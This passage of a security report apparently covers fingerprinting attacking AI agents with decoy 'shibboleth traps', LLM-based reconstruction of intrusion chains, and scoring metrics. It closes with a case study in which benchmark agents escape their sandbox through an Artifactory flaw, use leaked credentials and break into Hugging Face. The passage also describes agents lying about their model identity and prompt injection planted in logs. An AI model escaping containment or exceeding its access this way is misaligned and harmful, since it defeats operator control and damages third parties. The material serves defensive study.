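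The rhythm of an attack may be better evidence of an agent than its speed. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises a case in which a web honeypot received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single address. The requests came in bursts with a "sawtooth" pattern, and the visitor switched tools and picked fake credentials out of comments in the page's code. This behaviour is consistent with an agent, but it is a single session and nobody confirmed what was behind it.

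JadePuffer's repair of its failed login is better evidence because it showed both speed and understanding. But nobody has measured how often defenders relying on such evidence would mistake a person or a script for an agent during a real intrusion.

Researchers have measured how well agents that browse websites can be recognised. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded six agent frameworks, human visitors and three traditional web crawlers on their own site, using request timing, technical details of each connection, and mouse and keyboard activity. A simple classifier identified every kind of visitor correctly, and its F1 score passed 60 percent after only three requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated them well, while the browser's technical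 details were less useful.

An intruder on W would probably leave fewer such clues. Pasquini and colleagues published an excerpt from one simulated attack in which every request came from a command-line program, which produces no mouse movements. The browsing studies also took place under controlled conditions, so their error rates may not hold for visitors to a busy public website.

### Designing a decoy that separates agents

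In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues published the most detailed study of how to identify the model and harness behind an attack. They assume the defender can record the requests that reach a decoy and the commands that run on it, but can't see the agent's instructions, reasoning or tool calls, or question the model. The defender also controls the decoy, and can design it so that different agents respond differently. The researchers call such a decoy a *shibboleth trap*, after the biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word revealed where a speaker came from.

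They describe each kind of interaction, such as a login or a form, as a gate g, and measure how well it separates two agents with the *total variation distance*. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two agents send the input x, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if the agents behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap. The quality of a gate, δ(g), is the average distance over all pairs of different agents, where a different harness also counts as a different agent. With some invented probabilities, a login field and a free-text form compare like this:

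| Gate | Agent A | Agent B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login name: "admin", "root" or "deploy" | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change record: opens with a ticket number or with something else | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7 |

If A and B are equally common, the best guess after one interaction is right with probability (1 + TV) / 2, which is 55 percent for the login name and 85 percent for the change record.

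The average distance can be high even when the gate doesn't separate one pair of agents at all. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If 104 of those have a distance of 0.9 and the last has a distance of 0, the average is still 0.89.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Pasquini and colleagues estimated the quality of their traps from simulated attacks. Claude Opus 5 designed each trap, several agents attacked it, and another agent tested whether it could tell the recordings apart. The researchers also had each attacker interviewed afterwards about whether it had suspected a decoy. The trap was then revised and the cycle repeated.

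One of the resulting traps poses as a server that issues deployment keys for electricity substations. A client has to state which model it uses before it can connect, then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it gets the keys. Both requirements resemble ordinary company procedure, so the trap doesn't need a message addressed to a language model. In a direct comparison, this approach revealed the true model in 14 of 15 runs.

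### Declared names and writing style

The stated model name is *declared* evidence. Agents gave a name in 95 percent of the runs on the three traps that required one, but in 32 percent they gave at least one false name. The false names were mostly placeholders or the names of retired models. Agents running 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. One agent running Grok 4.6 opened 123 connections under 69 different spellings and names, and gave its true name only once.

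The researchers therefore reject any name on a list of common false names and accept the first valid name that remains. With this rule, they identify the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent when they accept the very first name.

The texts that the agent writes are *behavioural* evidence, which the classifier processes in four steps:

1. It breaks each text into fragments of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to fragments that are rare in other texts.
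2. It averages the counts over all the texts from one attack, which gives a list of numbers f, the attack's fingerprint.
3. It compares f with a template T_m for each known model m, which is the average fingerprint of a few recorded attacks by that model.
4. It chooses the model with the highest value of cos(f − μ, T_m − μ), where μ is the average of the known fingerprints and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction.

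Subtracting μ removes what all the models have in common, such as the vocabulary of change records. To add a new model, the defender only has to record a few of its attacks and store another template.

The combined method uses the declared name if there is a valid one and the writing otherwise. This table shows how often each method identified the right model out of 15, in percent:

| Trap | Declared name | Writing | Combined |
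|---|---|---|---|
| Substation keys | 88 | 45 | 91 |
| Change desk, which reviews requests from other agents | 90 | 54 | 92 |
| Login server | 84 | not used | not used |

Most of the 90 percent accuracy thus comes from agents that gave their own name. Identification from the writing alone is right about half the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Its accuracy varies widely between models, from 81 percent of runs for Grok 4.6 to 21 percent for GLM-5.3, pooled over the traps.

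In further tests, the researchers left one kind of task or one harness out of the classifier's training data. Combined accuracy stayed at 90 to 92 percent, mainly because declared names don't depend on training. Accuracy from the writing alone dropped from 45 to 36 percent on the substation trap when the task was new to the classifier.

Some conditions of the experiment made identification easier. Each agent started on a fresh machine in a private network and was told to attack one decoy, with no legitimate visitors or human intruders who could be mistaken for it. The attacks covered seven kinds of task, from finding flaws to staying unnoticed, each worded in five ways. The researchers used three general-purpose harnesses, plus Claude Code for Claude Opus 5. They left out several of the most capable commercial models, which refused the tasks. They had also tuned the traps on the five models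 that were hardest to identify, and all five were among the 15 tested, so accuracy could be lower for models not used in the design.

### Traces of the harness

Harnesses have little effect on an agent's writing, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate trap that detects differences in how they work. The trap poses as a system that updates a fleet of machines, and it records three kinds of evidence:

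- Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. If the agent then tries to log in with the shortened version, the trap receives it.
- Each harness has its own limit on how long a command may run. The trap leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent gives up or moves on.
- Some harnesses carry out several tool calls at once, while others carry them out one at a time, so the requests either overlap or don't.

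This method identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. The published percentages are consistent with six errors in 72 runs. In 44 percent of runs, the evidence clearly indicated one harness, and the identification was always correct. Most of the rest relied on weaker clues that could have come from the model instead of the harness, such as a time limit the model set itself. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so those runs can't show whether the traces came from the harness or the model.

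### Agents with orders to hide their identity

An operator can simply tell an agent to lie about its model. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the change desk with six models, one kind of task and three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs. Accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

| Method | No order to lie | Order to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95 | 8 |
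| Writing | 81 | 77 |
| Combined, accepting a declared name only if the model has a template | 100 | 79 |

The original combined method also dropped to 8 percent, because it accepts any valid name. The repaired method works here because none of the three false names belonged to a model with a template. If an operator chose a false name that belonged to such a model, the repaired method would accept it.

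The 77 percent result for writing is encouraging but probably overstates how well the classifier would do in general use. The classifier had been trained on all six models doing this kind of task in the same harnesses, and it scored only 54 percent on the same trap in the larger experiment. The agents had also been told to lie about their names, but had not been told to disguise their style.

Some operators already try to hide such clues. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes instructions that a decoy AI service captured from somebody directing an agent at a French auction site. The agent was told not to use the name "Strix", or any other identifiable marker, in its requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that a similar decoy run by Symantec recorded a complete set of instructions. When a decoy captures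 an agent's instructions, the defender has the harness's own prompt and needs to infer less from the agent's behaviour. But these decoys catch only operators who steal access to AI models.

### Commands, clicks and pauses

*Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) identifies an agent from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it named the right model family in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 45 to 54 percent for identification from writing. But *Trace* only had to choose among seven models, each from a different family, and all of them did the same task in one scenario. The training and test sessions also came from the same mix. *Trace* didn't try to identify the harness or to tell apart two versions from one family, which is harder than telling families apart.

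Commands have an advantage over written texts because an intruder on an ordinary server will run commands but has no reason to write a risk assessment. On the example network, a company could record commands on W itself, though nobody has shown that the 98 percent figure would hold on a real server with other users.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested how well a model can be identified from harmless browsing. They had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, and recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. With a single harness, F1 scores ranged from 45 percent for the least recognisable model to 96 percent for the most recognisable.

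Timing was the strongest clue in this experiment. The models differed more in how long they paused, and how much their pauses varied, than in which actions they chose. When the researchers added random delays, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. After they retrained it on delayed recordings, it relied more on where and what the models clicked and regained most of its accuracy. A defender who uses timing should therefore expect detection to fail suddenly if attackers change their pace, and will need recordings of the new pace to retrain the classifier.

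The results also depended heavily on the harness. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on the other, while training on both brought the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Recognition also required many recorded events, with an average F1 score of 0.27 after ten, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. If attacks follow a similar pattern, an agent that gets from W to D in a few dozen actions could finish before the company knows which model it is.

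### What a match is worth

Knowing the model and harness can help a correlator link alerts that have no address or account in common. Suppose a decoy receives one agent visit on Monday and another from a different address on Thursday, and both match the same model and harness. If 2 percent of attacking agents use that combination, the match is up to 50 times as likely with a single attacker as with two unrelated ones. If 40 percent use it, this likelihood ratio is at most 2.5. Classifier errors reduce both figures.

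Even a rare combination doesn't identify the operator, because anybody can download the same harness and rent the same model. The operator's instructions would be a more distinctive link. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies how to detect that two scam chatbots run on the same hidden instructions. However, investigators can talk to a chatbot, whereas a company under attack can only observe the agent's actions.

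A match can also help the company choose a forecast. If it has recorded several kinds of agent in a replica of its network, it can use the forecast for the kind that seems to be attacking. It should keep the other forecasts available, since even the best method for the substation trap was wrong in about one run in ten.

Models that the defender has never recorded are harder to identify. The writing classifier always picks the nearest template, so it gives an unknown model the name of a known one. The defender can avoid this error if the agent declares its own name. In a small trial on the internet, Pasquini and colleagues recorded an attacker that declared itself as DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which they had tested. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect unknown models from browsing alone. Their score was the probability that a recording from an unknown model looks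 more unfamiliar than one from a known model, so guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best reached 0.84. But one model scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although it was the easiest to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it.

New versions of a known model cause a milder form of the same problem. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and found that each had recognisable habits, but that similar models, and models trained on another model's output, behaved more alike. A template built from an earlier version may therefore identify the model family but not the version.

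Some attack agents can recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report that one agent, instructed to look for honeypots, correctly identified open-source ones in 97 percent of cases. Agents may still use decoys, however. *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, a sponsored interview by Kantrowitz, quotes the head of the security company Horizon3, who claims that agents used planted decoys 92 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for expert human testers. The figures come from the company's own research, and the interview gives no details of the test.

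None of these methods can distinguish an intruder's agent from a legitimate one that uses the same model and harness. If the agent that answers sales questions on F also runs on DeepSeek in OpenClaw, its writing and timing will match the intruder's. Even a visit to a decoy isn't conclusive, because a company's own agent may open one while looking for a way around an error, much as Irregular's agents went looking for passwords. The company can check whether the visitor was its own agent by comparing the visit with its tool-call records. If the records are complete and no run matches, the agent belongs to someone else.

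## Reconstructing a chain and scoring the result

A company that finds an intruder's agent on its network has to stop the attack and then find out everything the agent did. *Detection* means raising an alarm while the attack is still going on, and *reconstruction* means working out the full chain from a single alarm. On the example network, an alarm at e3 justifies cutting W off from D. But if nobody traces the chain back to e2, the stolen password stays valid and the intruder can use it to return.

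A fast detector can be useful even if it misses most of the chain. Reconstructing the chain can take hours, but a mistake may lead the company to repair the wrong machine.

### How a language model investigates an alert

Li and colleagues report that an analyst takes 10 to 20 minutes to search the logs by hand for each serious alert. The internet company they worked with gets hundreds of these alerts a day, and 300 would take 50 to 100 hours. Companies have therefore started giving the job to language models. Hugging Face used one in its forensics after the July 2026 intrusion.

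The investigation starts from one alert, the *seed alert*. The model queries the logs, discards results that look irrelevant, forms a hypothesis about what happened and queries again to test it. If the seed alert is an unusual login on D, the model traces it back through the shell on W to an outside request, much as BackTracker does. Its report should attach evidence to every claim, like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded or inferred |
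|---|---|---|
| The web server started a shell (e1) | Process record on W | Recorded |
| An outside request caused this (e1) | The request arrived a moment earlier | Inferred |
| The shell read the credential file (e2) | File record on W | Recorded |
| The shell connected to D (e3) | Connection record on W, login record on D | Recorded |
| The intruder logged in with the password from that file | The account matches, and the read came first | Inferred |

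The last claim matters most for the repair. If it is wrong, the intruder has another password and changing this one won't help.

Li and colleagues' system, SherAgent, limits what the model can do at each stage. The model fills in query templates, such as one for the origin of a file, instead of writing queries freely. If a query finds nothing useful, SherAgent widens it, for example by dropping the file extension or searching the whole folder. The model then picks up to three related events and adds them to a tree of findings. The tree shows which branches are finished and which are unexplored, so the model can go back when a branch turns up nothing useful. When a record is missing, SherAgent can still join two events, but it labels the link a "potential correlation".

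SherAgent stops when it finds an entry point that matches one of five types: a downloaded file, an exploited flaw, a guessed password, a command sent through security software, or a compromised supplier. It reports failure if it runs out of branches first. A login with a valid stolen key doesn't clearly fit any of the five, so it could be hard for SherAgent to recognise.

The other system, ProvAgent, combines Yan and colleagues' learned detector with four language-model agents. An Analyst compares each object the detector has flagged with the normal behaviour of similar objects and drops those with a harmless explanation. An Investigator examines the events around the remaining objects and suggests new leads, which the Analyst must confirm. A Leader arranges the findings into an attack and looks for gaps. If the findings include lateral movement but no credential theft, for instance, it has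 the Analyst and Investigator look for one. A Reporter writes up the result.

Looking for gaps could help ProvAgent find e2 from evidence of e1 and e3. But if the Leader can't fit the findings into a coherent attack, it treats the remaining ones as false alarms. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed list of attack stages may not suit intrusions that reorder or blur them. An agent with an unexpected goal could leave real traces that the Leader dismisses because they don't resemble a familiar attack.

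### How often the two systems are right

Li and colleagues tested SherAgent three times on each of 175 cases that analysts had solved, 125 of which had missing records. SherAgent succeeded in 90 percent of the runs on those 125 cases and 99 percent of the runs on cases with complete logs. In the company's normal work, only about 11 percent of cases have missing records. With that mix, the same success rates would give about 98 percent overall, so the success rate of more than 96 percent from daily spot checks is plausible.

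However, an investigation counts as a success if it finds the correct entry point. On the example network, a report that traced the login on D back to the outside request on W would succeed even if it left out e2. The 96 percent therefore measures how often SherAgent finds the entry point, not how often it gets the whole chain right.

SherAgent failed mainly for reasons that a better model wouldn't fix. Among the failures that Li and colleagues analysed, 62 percent happened because the company had already deleted the earliest logs, 34 percent because irrelevant records hid the right branch, and less than 4 percent because the model drew unfounded conclusions. Keeping logs for longer would probably help more than changing the model, although success did range from 85 to 92 percent across four models.

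An investigation costs about $0.10 and takes 185 seconds with the best model, so investigating 300 alerts would cost about $30. In a survey of ten analysts at the security centre that uses SherAgent, half said it saved them more than ten minutes per case.

Yan and colleagues tested ProvAgent's investigations on five staged attacks with 49 indicators of compromise in total, such as malicious files and addresses. The detector alone found 14. Investigation raised the total to 33 with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 40 with GPT-5.2. They call the results near-complete, which fits 40 out of 49 better than 33. The comparison doesn't include the number of wrong indicators in each report.

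ProvAgent's advertised minimum cost of $0.06 a day comes from running the cheaper model on the less demanding of two recordings. On the other recording, three days of logs cost $1.21 with DeepSeek and $9.38 with GPT-5.2. Investigating a day's logs takes about 15 minutes on average.

### What each score measures

"Success" can mean finding the entry point, most of the indicators or the entire chain, so a single success rate says little without its definition. Five scores cover most of what a company needs to know:

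| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Step recall | Attack steps found ÷ attack steps taken |
| Chain recall | Attacks with every step found and correctly linked ÷ all attacks |
| Link precision | Correct links reported ÷ all links reported |
| False alarms per day | Alarms without an attack behind them ÷ days of monitoring |
| Time to detection | Time of the first correct alarm − time of the first attack step |

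A program can do well on step recall and badly on chain recall. Suppose a company tests two programs, P and Q, on ten attacks that each consist of steps e1, e2 and e3. P finds e1 and e3 every time but never e2. Q finds and links all three steps in six attacks and finds nothing in the other four.

| | Step recall | Chain recall | Attacks with at least one step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 of 30 (67%) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
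| Q | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

P has the higher step recall but never finds the stolen password, so Q is better for reconstruction. P is better for raising alerts, though, because it detects every attack, while Q misses four completely.

The gap between step recall and the share of chains found in full grows with chain length. A program that finds each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, has a step recall of 90 percent at any chain length. It finds all three steps of a short chain 73 percent of the time. For a chain of 32 steps, like the simulated attack that AISI uses to test models, it finds every step only about 3 percent of the time (0.9³²).

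High step recall can also hide poor link precision. Suppose a program finds e1, e2, e3 and two harmless events on W, and links every pair. Step recall is 100 percent, but link precision is 30 percent because only three of the ten links are correct: e1 to e2, e1 to e3 and e2 to e3.

False alarms are the easiest errors to hide, because a program that flags everything has perfect recall. When Yan and colleagues ran an earlier detector, ThreaTrace, on a recording of one machine, it found all 2,905 objects connected with the attack by flagging all of the roughly 1.4 million objects in the recording. Their own detector is far more selective, but the base-rate problem still affects it. On one recording it flagged only 0.7 percent of the harmless objects, but this produced 1,941 false detections, compared with 19 correct ones, so about 99 percent of what it flagged was harmless.

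Orthrus, another earlier detector, flagged ten attack objects and no harmless ones on the same recording. Yan and colleagues criticise it for missing so much. It found nothing on one of their seven recordings, but on each of the other six it flagged at least one attack object and at most five harmless ones. An investigation needs only one correct seed alert, so a detector that raises very few alerts could work well with a language model that finds the remaining steps. However, one correct alert on a recording with several attacks would leave the other attacks undiscovered.

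### Two benchmarks for whole chains

In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models reconstruct chains of 2 to 68 steps. They made three versions of each of 23 incidents, with different amounts of irrelevant material, which gave 69 cases with 849 steps in total. A model could query a case's records for up to 15 turns, then had to submit an ordered list of steps with evidence for each. The best of six configurations got 39.6 percent of the steps right.

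The benchmark also shows where each step first went wrong. The model may have failed to retrieve the evidence, retrieved it but not used it, used only part of it, or put the step in the wrong order. Smaller models often left out evidence they had retrieved. Llama 4 Scout, for example, retrieved 72 percent of the relevant records but cited only 34 percent in its steps. GPT-5.5 retrieved 85 percent and cited 62 percent. Larger models more often put steps in the wrong order.

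In one case, GPT-5.5 found all nine steps and cited the right record for each. Its only mistake was placing a password-guessing step before two suspicious logins instead of after them. Step recall was 100 percent and 34 of the 36 pairs of steps (94 percent) were in the right order, but the chain as a whole was wrong.

Liu and colleagues mark a step wrong if it belongs to any misordered pair, so this one mistake made three of the nine steps count as wrong. Moving the last step of a 20-step chain to the front would make all 20 wrong. This scoring is strict, so the best configuration found more of the attacks than its score of 39.6 percent suggests.

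The strictness is harder to justify because the reference order mostly follows the records' timestamps and doesn't show which steps caused others. GPT-5.5's order could be the better explanation of the attack, since intruders usually guess a password before they log in with it. On the example network, e2 and e4 both depend on e1 but not on each other, so swapping them would lower the score without changing the explanation. A fairer test would penalise a swap only when one step made the other possible.

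In another respect, the benchmark is easier than real work. The average case contains only 186 records, many of them from close to the attack, while a company's logs may grow by millions of records a day. Even so, failures to find the evidence were more common in the cases with the most irrelevant material.

When Liu and colleagues raised one model's limit from 15 turns to 25, it found more evidence but didn't use it any better, and the average amount of text it used rose by about 40 percent. A more structured workflow helped more. In a small test of 12 cases, the model kept a running draft of the chain and checked that evidence supported each step. Compared with retrieval alone, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 76 to 94 percent, and the share of relevant evidence that the model found but left out fell from 31 to 5 percent.

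*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to draw a graph of each attack from security logs, without a seed alert or any other clue. The benchmark has 450 cases, but 318 contain a single attack step and so don't test whether agents can reconstruct a chain. Only ten are in the hardest group, which averages 83 log files per case. Another language model compared the agents' graphs with reference graphs and scored them from 0 to 1.

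The best score for identifying the steps of an attack, ignoring their order, was 0.77. When order and causes also counted, the best score was 0.65. These scores come from different systems, but individual systems also scored lower on the stricter measure. AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.69 for the steps alone and 0.50 with order and causes included. In the same test, 94 percent of its graphs had no technical errors and could be displayed, so an analyst can't judge a reconstruction by how tidy its graph looks.

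The scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with those of two human experts. The reference graphs are a weaker point, because Claude Opus 4.8 drafted them and GPT-4o checked them before experts reviewed the result. If a plausible mistake got past all three, an agent that made the same mistake would gain points for it.

### False links, invented steps and planted text

In one CyberClear case, AgentVerse's report named every program correctly but explained the attack wrongly. A Python program started a shell, which then separately ran a program that changes terminal settings and another that made a script executable. AgentVerse linked Python directly to the terminal program, then linked the terminal program to the permission change and to the script. None of these three links was real. An analyst who followed them would investigate a harmless program and might overlook the shell.

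False links can also join separate attacks. ProvAgent treats all of a day's alerts as one campaign, so it may combine two intruders' activity into a single attack. It would also split a week-long attack into seven. Yan and colleagues suggest connecting related findings across days and separating unrelated ones within a day. That would bring back the problems of alert correlation, which would be worse if one operator ran many agents at once.

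Invented steps are a particular risk when the logs don't contain the answer. Li and colleagues included 25 cases that nobody could solve. SherAgent claimed to have found an entry point in two or three of them, depending on the run, while the company's earlier tool did so in 17 to 22. The comparison is unfair to the earlier tool because the researchers chose these cases from its known errors. Still, the results show that SherAgent can often stop without an answer, which is what an analyst would want when there isn't one to find.

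Comparing events with normal activity also reduces false findings. When Yan and colleagues removed the Analyst's examples of how similar and identically named objects normally behave, it kept treating ordinary irregularities as attacks. The Investigator found more leads around each supposed attack, the Analyst confirmed those too, and the investigation never finished.

Chen and colleagues built CyberProvenance, a system that repeats suspected attack steps in an isolated test network and uses the results to correct its graph. Without this check, the system's average score dropped from 0.72 to 0.65. The check can expose a step that doesn't work, but it can't prove that a step happened. For example, a test would confirm that an intruder on W could attack F even if the real intruder never tried.

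Requiring evidence for every step has similar limits. Liu and colleagues' software removes any reference to a record that the model never retrieved, then any step left without evidence. This stops a model from making up records, but the model can still misread real ones. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that an agent's final success doesn't show whether it used its evidence faithfully.

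The logs may also contain text that the intruder wrote, such as file names, commands and web requests, and a model that investigates the attack has to read it. An intruder could use this text for prompt injection, or simply give a malicious file the name of a routine backup. SherAgent is more exposed to this than a program that follows only recorded causes, because it relies on names and commands to fill gaps in the log.

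Li and colleagues propose removing the parts of a command that have no effect and comparing each log entry with the rest of the findings. The first measure wouldn't help with a misleading file name. Under a stricter rule, text could be used as a lead, but only a recorded event would count as proof of a step. The investigating model should also have read-only access, so that planted text can at worst lead to a bad report.

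### The recordings behind the scores

Researchers still test many of these methods on a few old data sets:

| Data set | Recorded | Contents | Main weakness for testing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA 2000 | 2000 | Network traffic during staged attacks | Every multi-step attack has the same goal, and there is no description of the network |
| CPTC-2018 | 2018 | Alerts from a nine-hour student competition | There is no complete record of what the six teams did |
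| DARPA Transparent Computing | 2018 and 2019 | Events inside machines during staged attacks | Very few objects belong to an attack, and researchers disagree about some labels |
| OpTC | 2019 | Events inside the machines of a larger, simulated company | A few noisy actions can dominate the score |

In DARPA 2000, a program that always predicts a flood of traffic would be right about the end of every chain. CPTC-2018 has no list of the steps each team took, so nobody can calculate chain recall. The two newer sets are better for reconstruction because they include descriptions of the attacks and the events that make up a provenance graph.

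The newer sets still have labeling problems. Yan and colleagues left out one Transparent Computing recording, from Android devices, because the labels they used didn't match DARPA's documentation. Their published results also contain what look like copying errors. On one recording, the figures for ProvAgent add up to 72 attack objects, while those for every other detector add up to 68. On another, a competing detector has the same four figures as ProvAgent. Small differences between detectors in these results are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

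Port scans, which Yan and colleagues blame for inflated scores, are easier to correct for. Their investigation test counts a repeated scan as one indicator, which is much closer to counting attack steps.

DARPA has published descriptions of the Transparent Computing attacks, and a language model's training data may include them. If the model correctly reconstructs an attack from 2018, part of its answer may be memorized, a problem older detectors didn't have. Tests on newly staged attacks would avoid this.

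All four data sets are older than the language-model agents that now carry out attacks. Public records of such agents exist, including the 400 logs Erdem published, but these cover attacks on a single machine and so contain no lateral movement. A proper test of reconstruction would need a data set that contains an agent's attack across several machines, ordinary work by other users, and a list of the steps the agent took. A company can produce such a data set in a replica of its own network if it keeps the attacking agent's tool-call records, which contain the true order of the steps and every failed attempt.

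### When 75 seconds are left

A perfect reconstruction can still come too late to protect the data. Suppose an agent takes step e1 at 0 seconds, e2 at 30 and e3 at 60, and has copied all the customer records from D by 180 seconds. Each alert arrives 45 seconds after its step. A rule that needs all three alerts fires at 105 seconds, which leaves 75 seconds to stop the copying.

If the alarm waits 20 minutes in an analyst's queue, the analyst opens it almost 19 minutes after the last record was copied. SherAgent would also be too slow. It takes 185 seconds, so it would finish at 290 seconds if it started with the alarm and at 230 if it started with the first alert. Only an automatic response could save some of the data.

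A rule that needs fewer alerts fires earlier but is wrong more often. The next table uses the likelihood ratios from the example on alert correlation, where the three alerts were independent and an attack had odds of 1 to 10,000. It assumes the agent copies the records at a steady rate starting at 60 seconds and that the response takes effect immediately.

| Alerts needed | Rule fires at | Records already copied | Probability of an attack |
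|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 45 seconds | 0% | 0.5% |
| e1 and e2 | 75 seconds | 12.5% | 9% |
| e1, e2 and e3 | 105 seconds | 37.5% | 80% |

The best rule depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose the automatic response disconnects W, and customers can't place orders until somebody reconnects it. With two alerts, about one case in 11 is an attack. Acting then instead of waiting for the third alert saves a quarter of the records in that one case but causes about ten needless shutdowns. That is worthwhile only if losing all the records would do at least 40 times as much harm as one shutdown. Acting on the first alert instead of the second is worthwhile only if the loss would do at least about 1,500 times as much harm.

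When all three alerts occur, four in five cases are attacks, so disconnecting W is easy to justify. If false alerts are as rare as in the earlier example with 200 servers, and the rule requires all three alerts within the same hour, it would disconnect a healthy server about once every seven months. A company could probably accept that for a web shop, but perhaps not for a hospital system.

The calculation assumes the damage grows with the number of stolen records. If most of the damage comes from losing any records at all, a response at 105 seconds is worth less and an earlier one is worth more. The calculation also leaves out the time the response takes. If disconnecting W takes 20 seconds, the share of records lost under the three-alert rule rises from 37.5 to 54 percent.

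Faster alerts would speed up the response without causing more false shutdowns. If each alert took 15 seconds instead of 45, the company could still wait for three alerts and the rule would fire at 75 seconds, as quickly as the present two-alert rule does. The company should reduce this delay before loosening the rule.

The company can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. After the first alert, it could block connections to D from every program on W except the web software. This would stop e3 if the intruder was using a shell. Customers would notice nothing even if the alert was false, because only the web software normally needs D. But an agent that still controls W could turn to F or take over the web software's process, so the company should disconnect W completely once the evidence is strong enough.

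Intruders may try to exploit automatic responses. If three easy actions are enough to disconnect W, somebody who only wants to close the shop can trigger the rule on purpose. The company can limit the damage by restricting which machines software may disconnect, for how long, and how many at once without a person's approval. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that such limits on security agents lag behind what the agents can do. A fixed rule is also safer than a language model for this decision, because text planted in a log could lead the model not to disconnect a machine.

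Disconnecting W is better than switching it off or rebuilding it, because its memory and running processes may contain evidence that isn't in the logs. SherAgent or an analyst can then take as long as needed to reconstruct the chain. The company should reconnect W only after it knows about e2 and has changed the password, because the agent could otherwise repeat e3 within a minute of getting back in.

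## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test case

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took offline a server that its own test agents had taken over. It restarted the tests two days later, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has a fuller public record than any other intrusion by autonomous agents. As breached.company points out, there are four accounts: one each from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents exploited, and a joint one from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI. The accounts agree on the main events, so the case is a good test of the methods described so far.

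The agents were working on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model has to write a working exploit for each of 898 real software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agent could download software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

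### From the sandbox to the clusters

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a UTC time for most of the steps. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through an unreported flaw in Artifactory. On 9 July they took control of a code-testing machine that a customer of the cloud service Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as their base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset.

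The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's own systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. One of them had uploaded a malicious dataset, and the *worker* (a program that processes uploaded data) that opened it returned its own secrets. At 16:07, another dataset made a worker run an agent's commands. By about midnight, agents had full control of at least one machine and administrator access to a *cluster*, a group of jointly managed machines that run a company's programs. They joined the company's internal network and downloaded private benchmark files and source code over the next day and a half.

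Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which came out on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives its daily counts:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Taking over the base and setting up a channel for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
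| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and removing traces |

These add up to 17,613, the total in an interactive replay by Hugging Face. The last action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access.

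The total of about 17,600 is a count of the agents' actions, not of events that Hugging Face's sensors could have caught. According to an extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the company reconstructed the actions from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from their base while fighting the intrusion. It then matched the actions with its platform's records. At least 4,914 of them, or 28 percent, came before the agents had obtained anything from a Hugging Face worker. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

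The two companies' records also disagree on some times. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, agents were running commands on the base machine with full rights from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first record of any code running there is from 08:30. A program that joined the two records by time alone would put some effects before their causes.

### The signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had three alerts about its agents between late June and the discovery of 20 July:

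| Date | Signal | What responders concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Port scanning inside the research environment | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working under the agents' heavy use | Somebody had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
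| 19 July | Unusual calls to an identity service | The calls came from an ExploitGym run | They stopped the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

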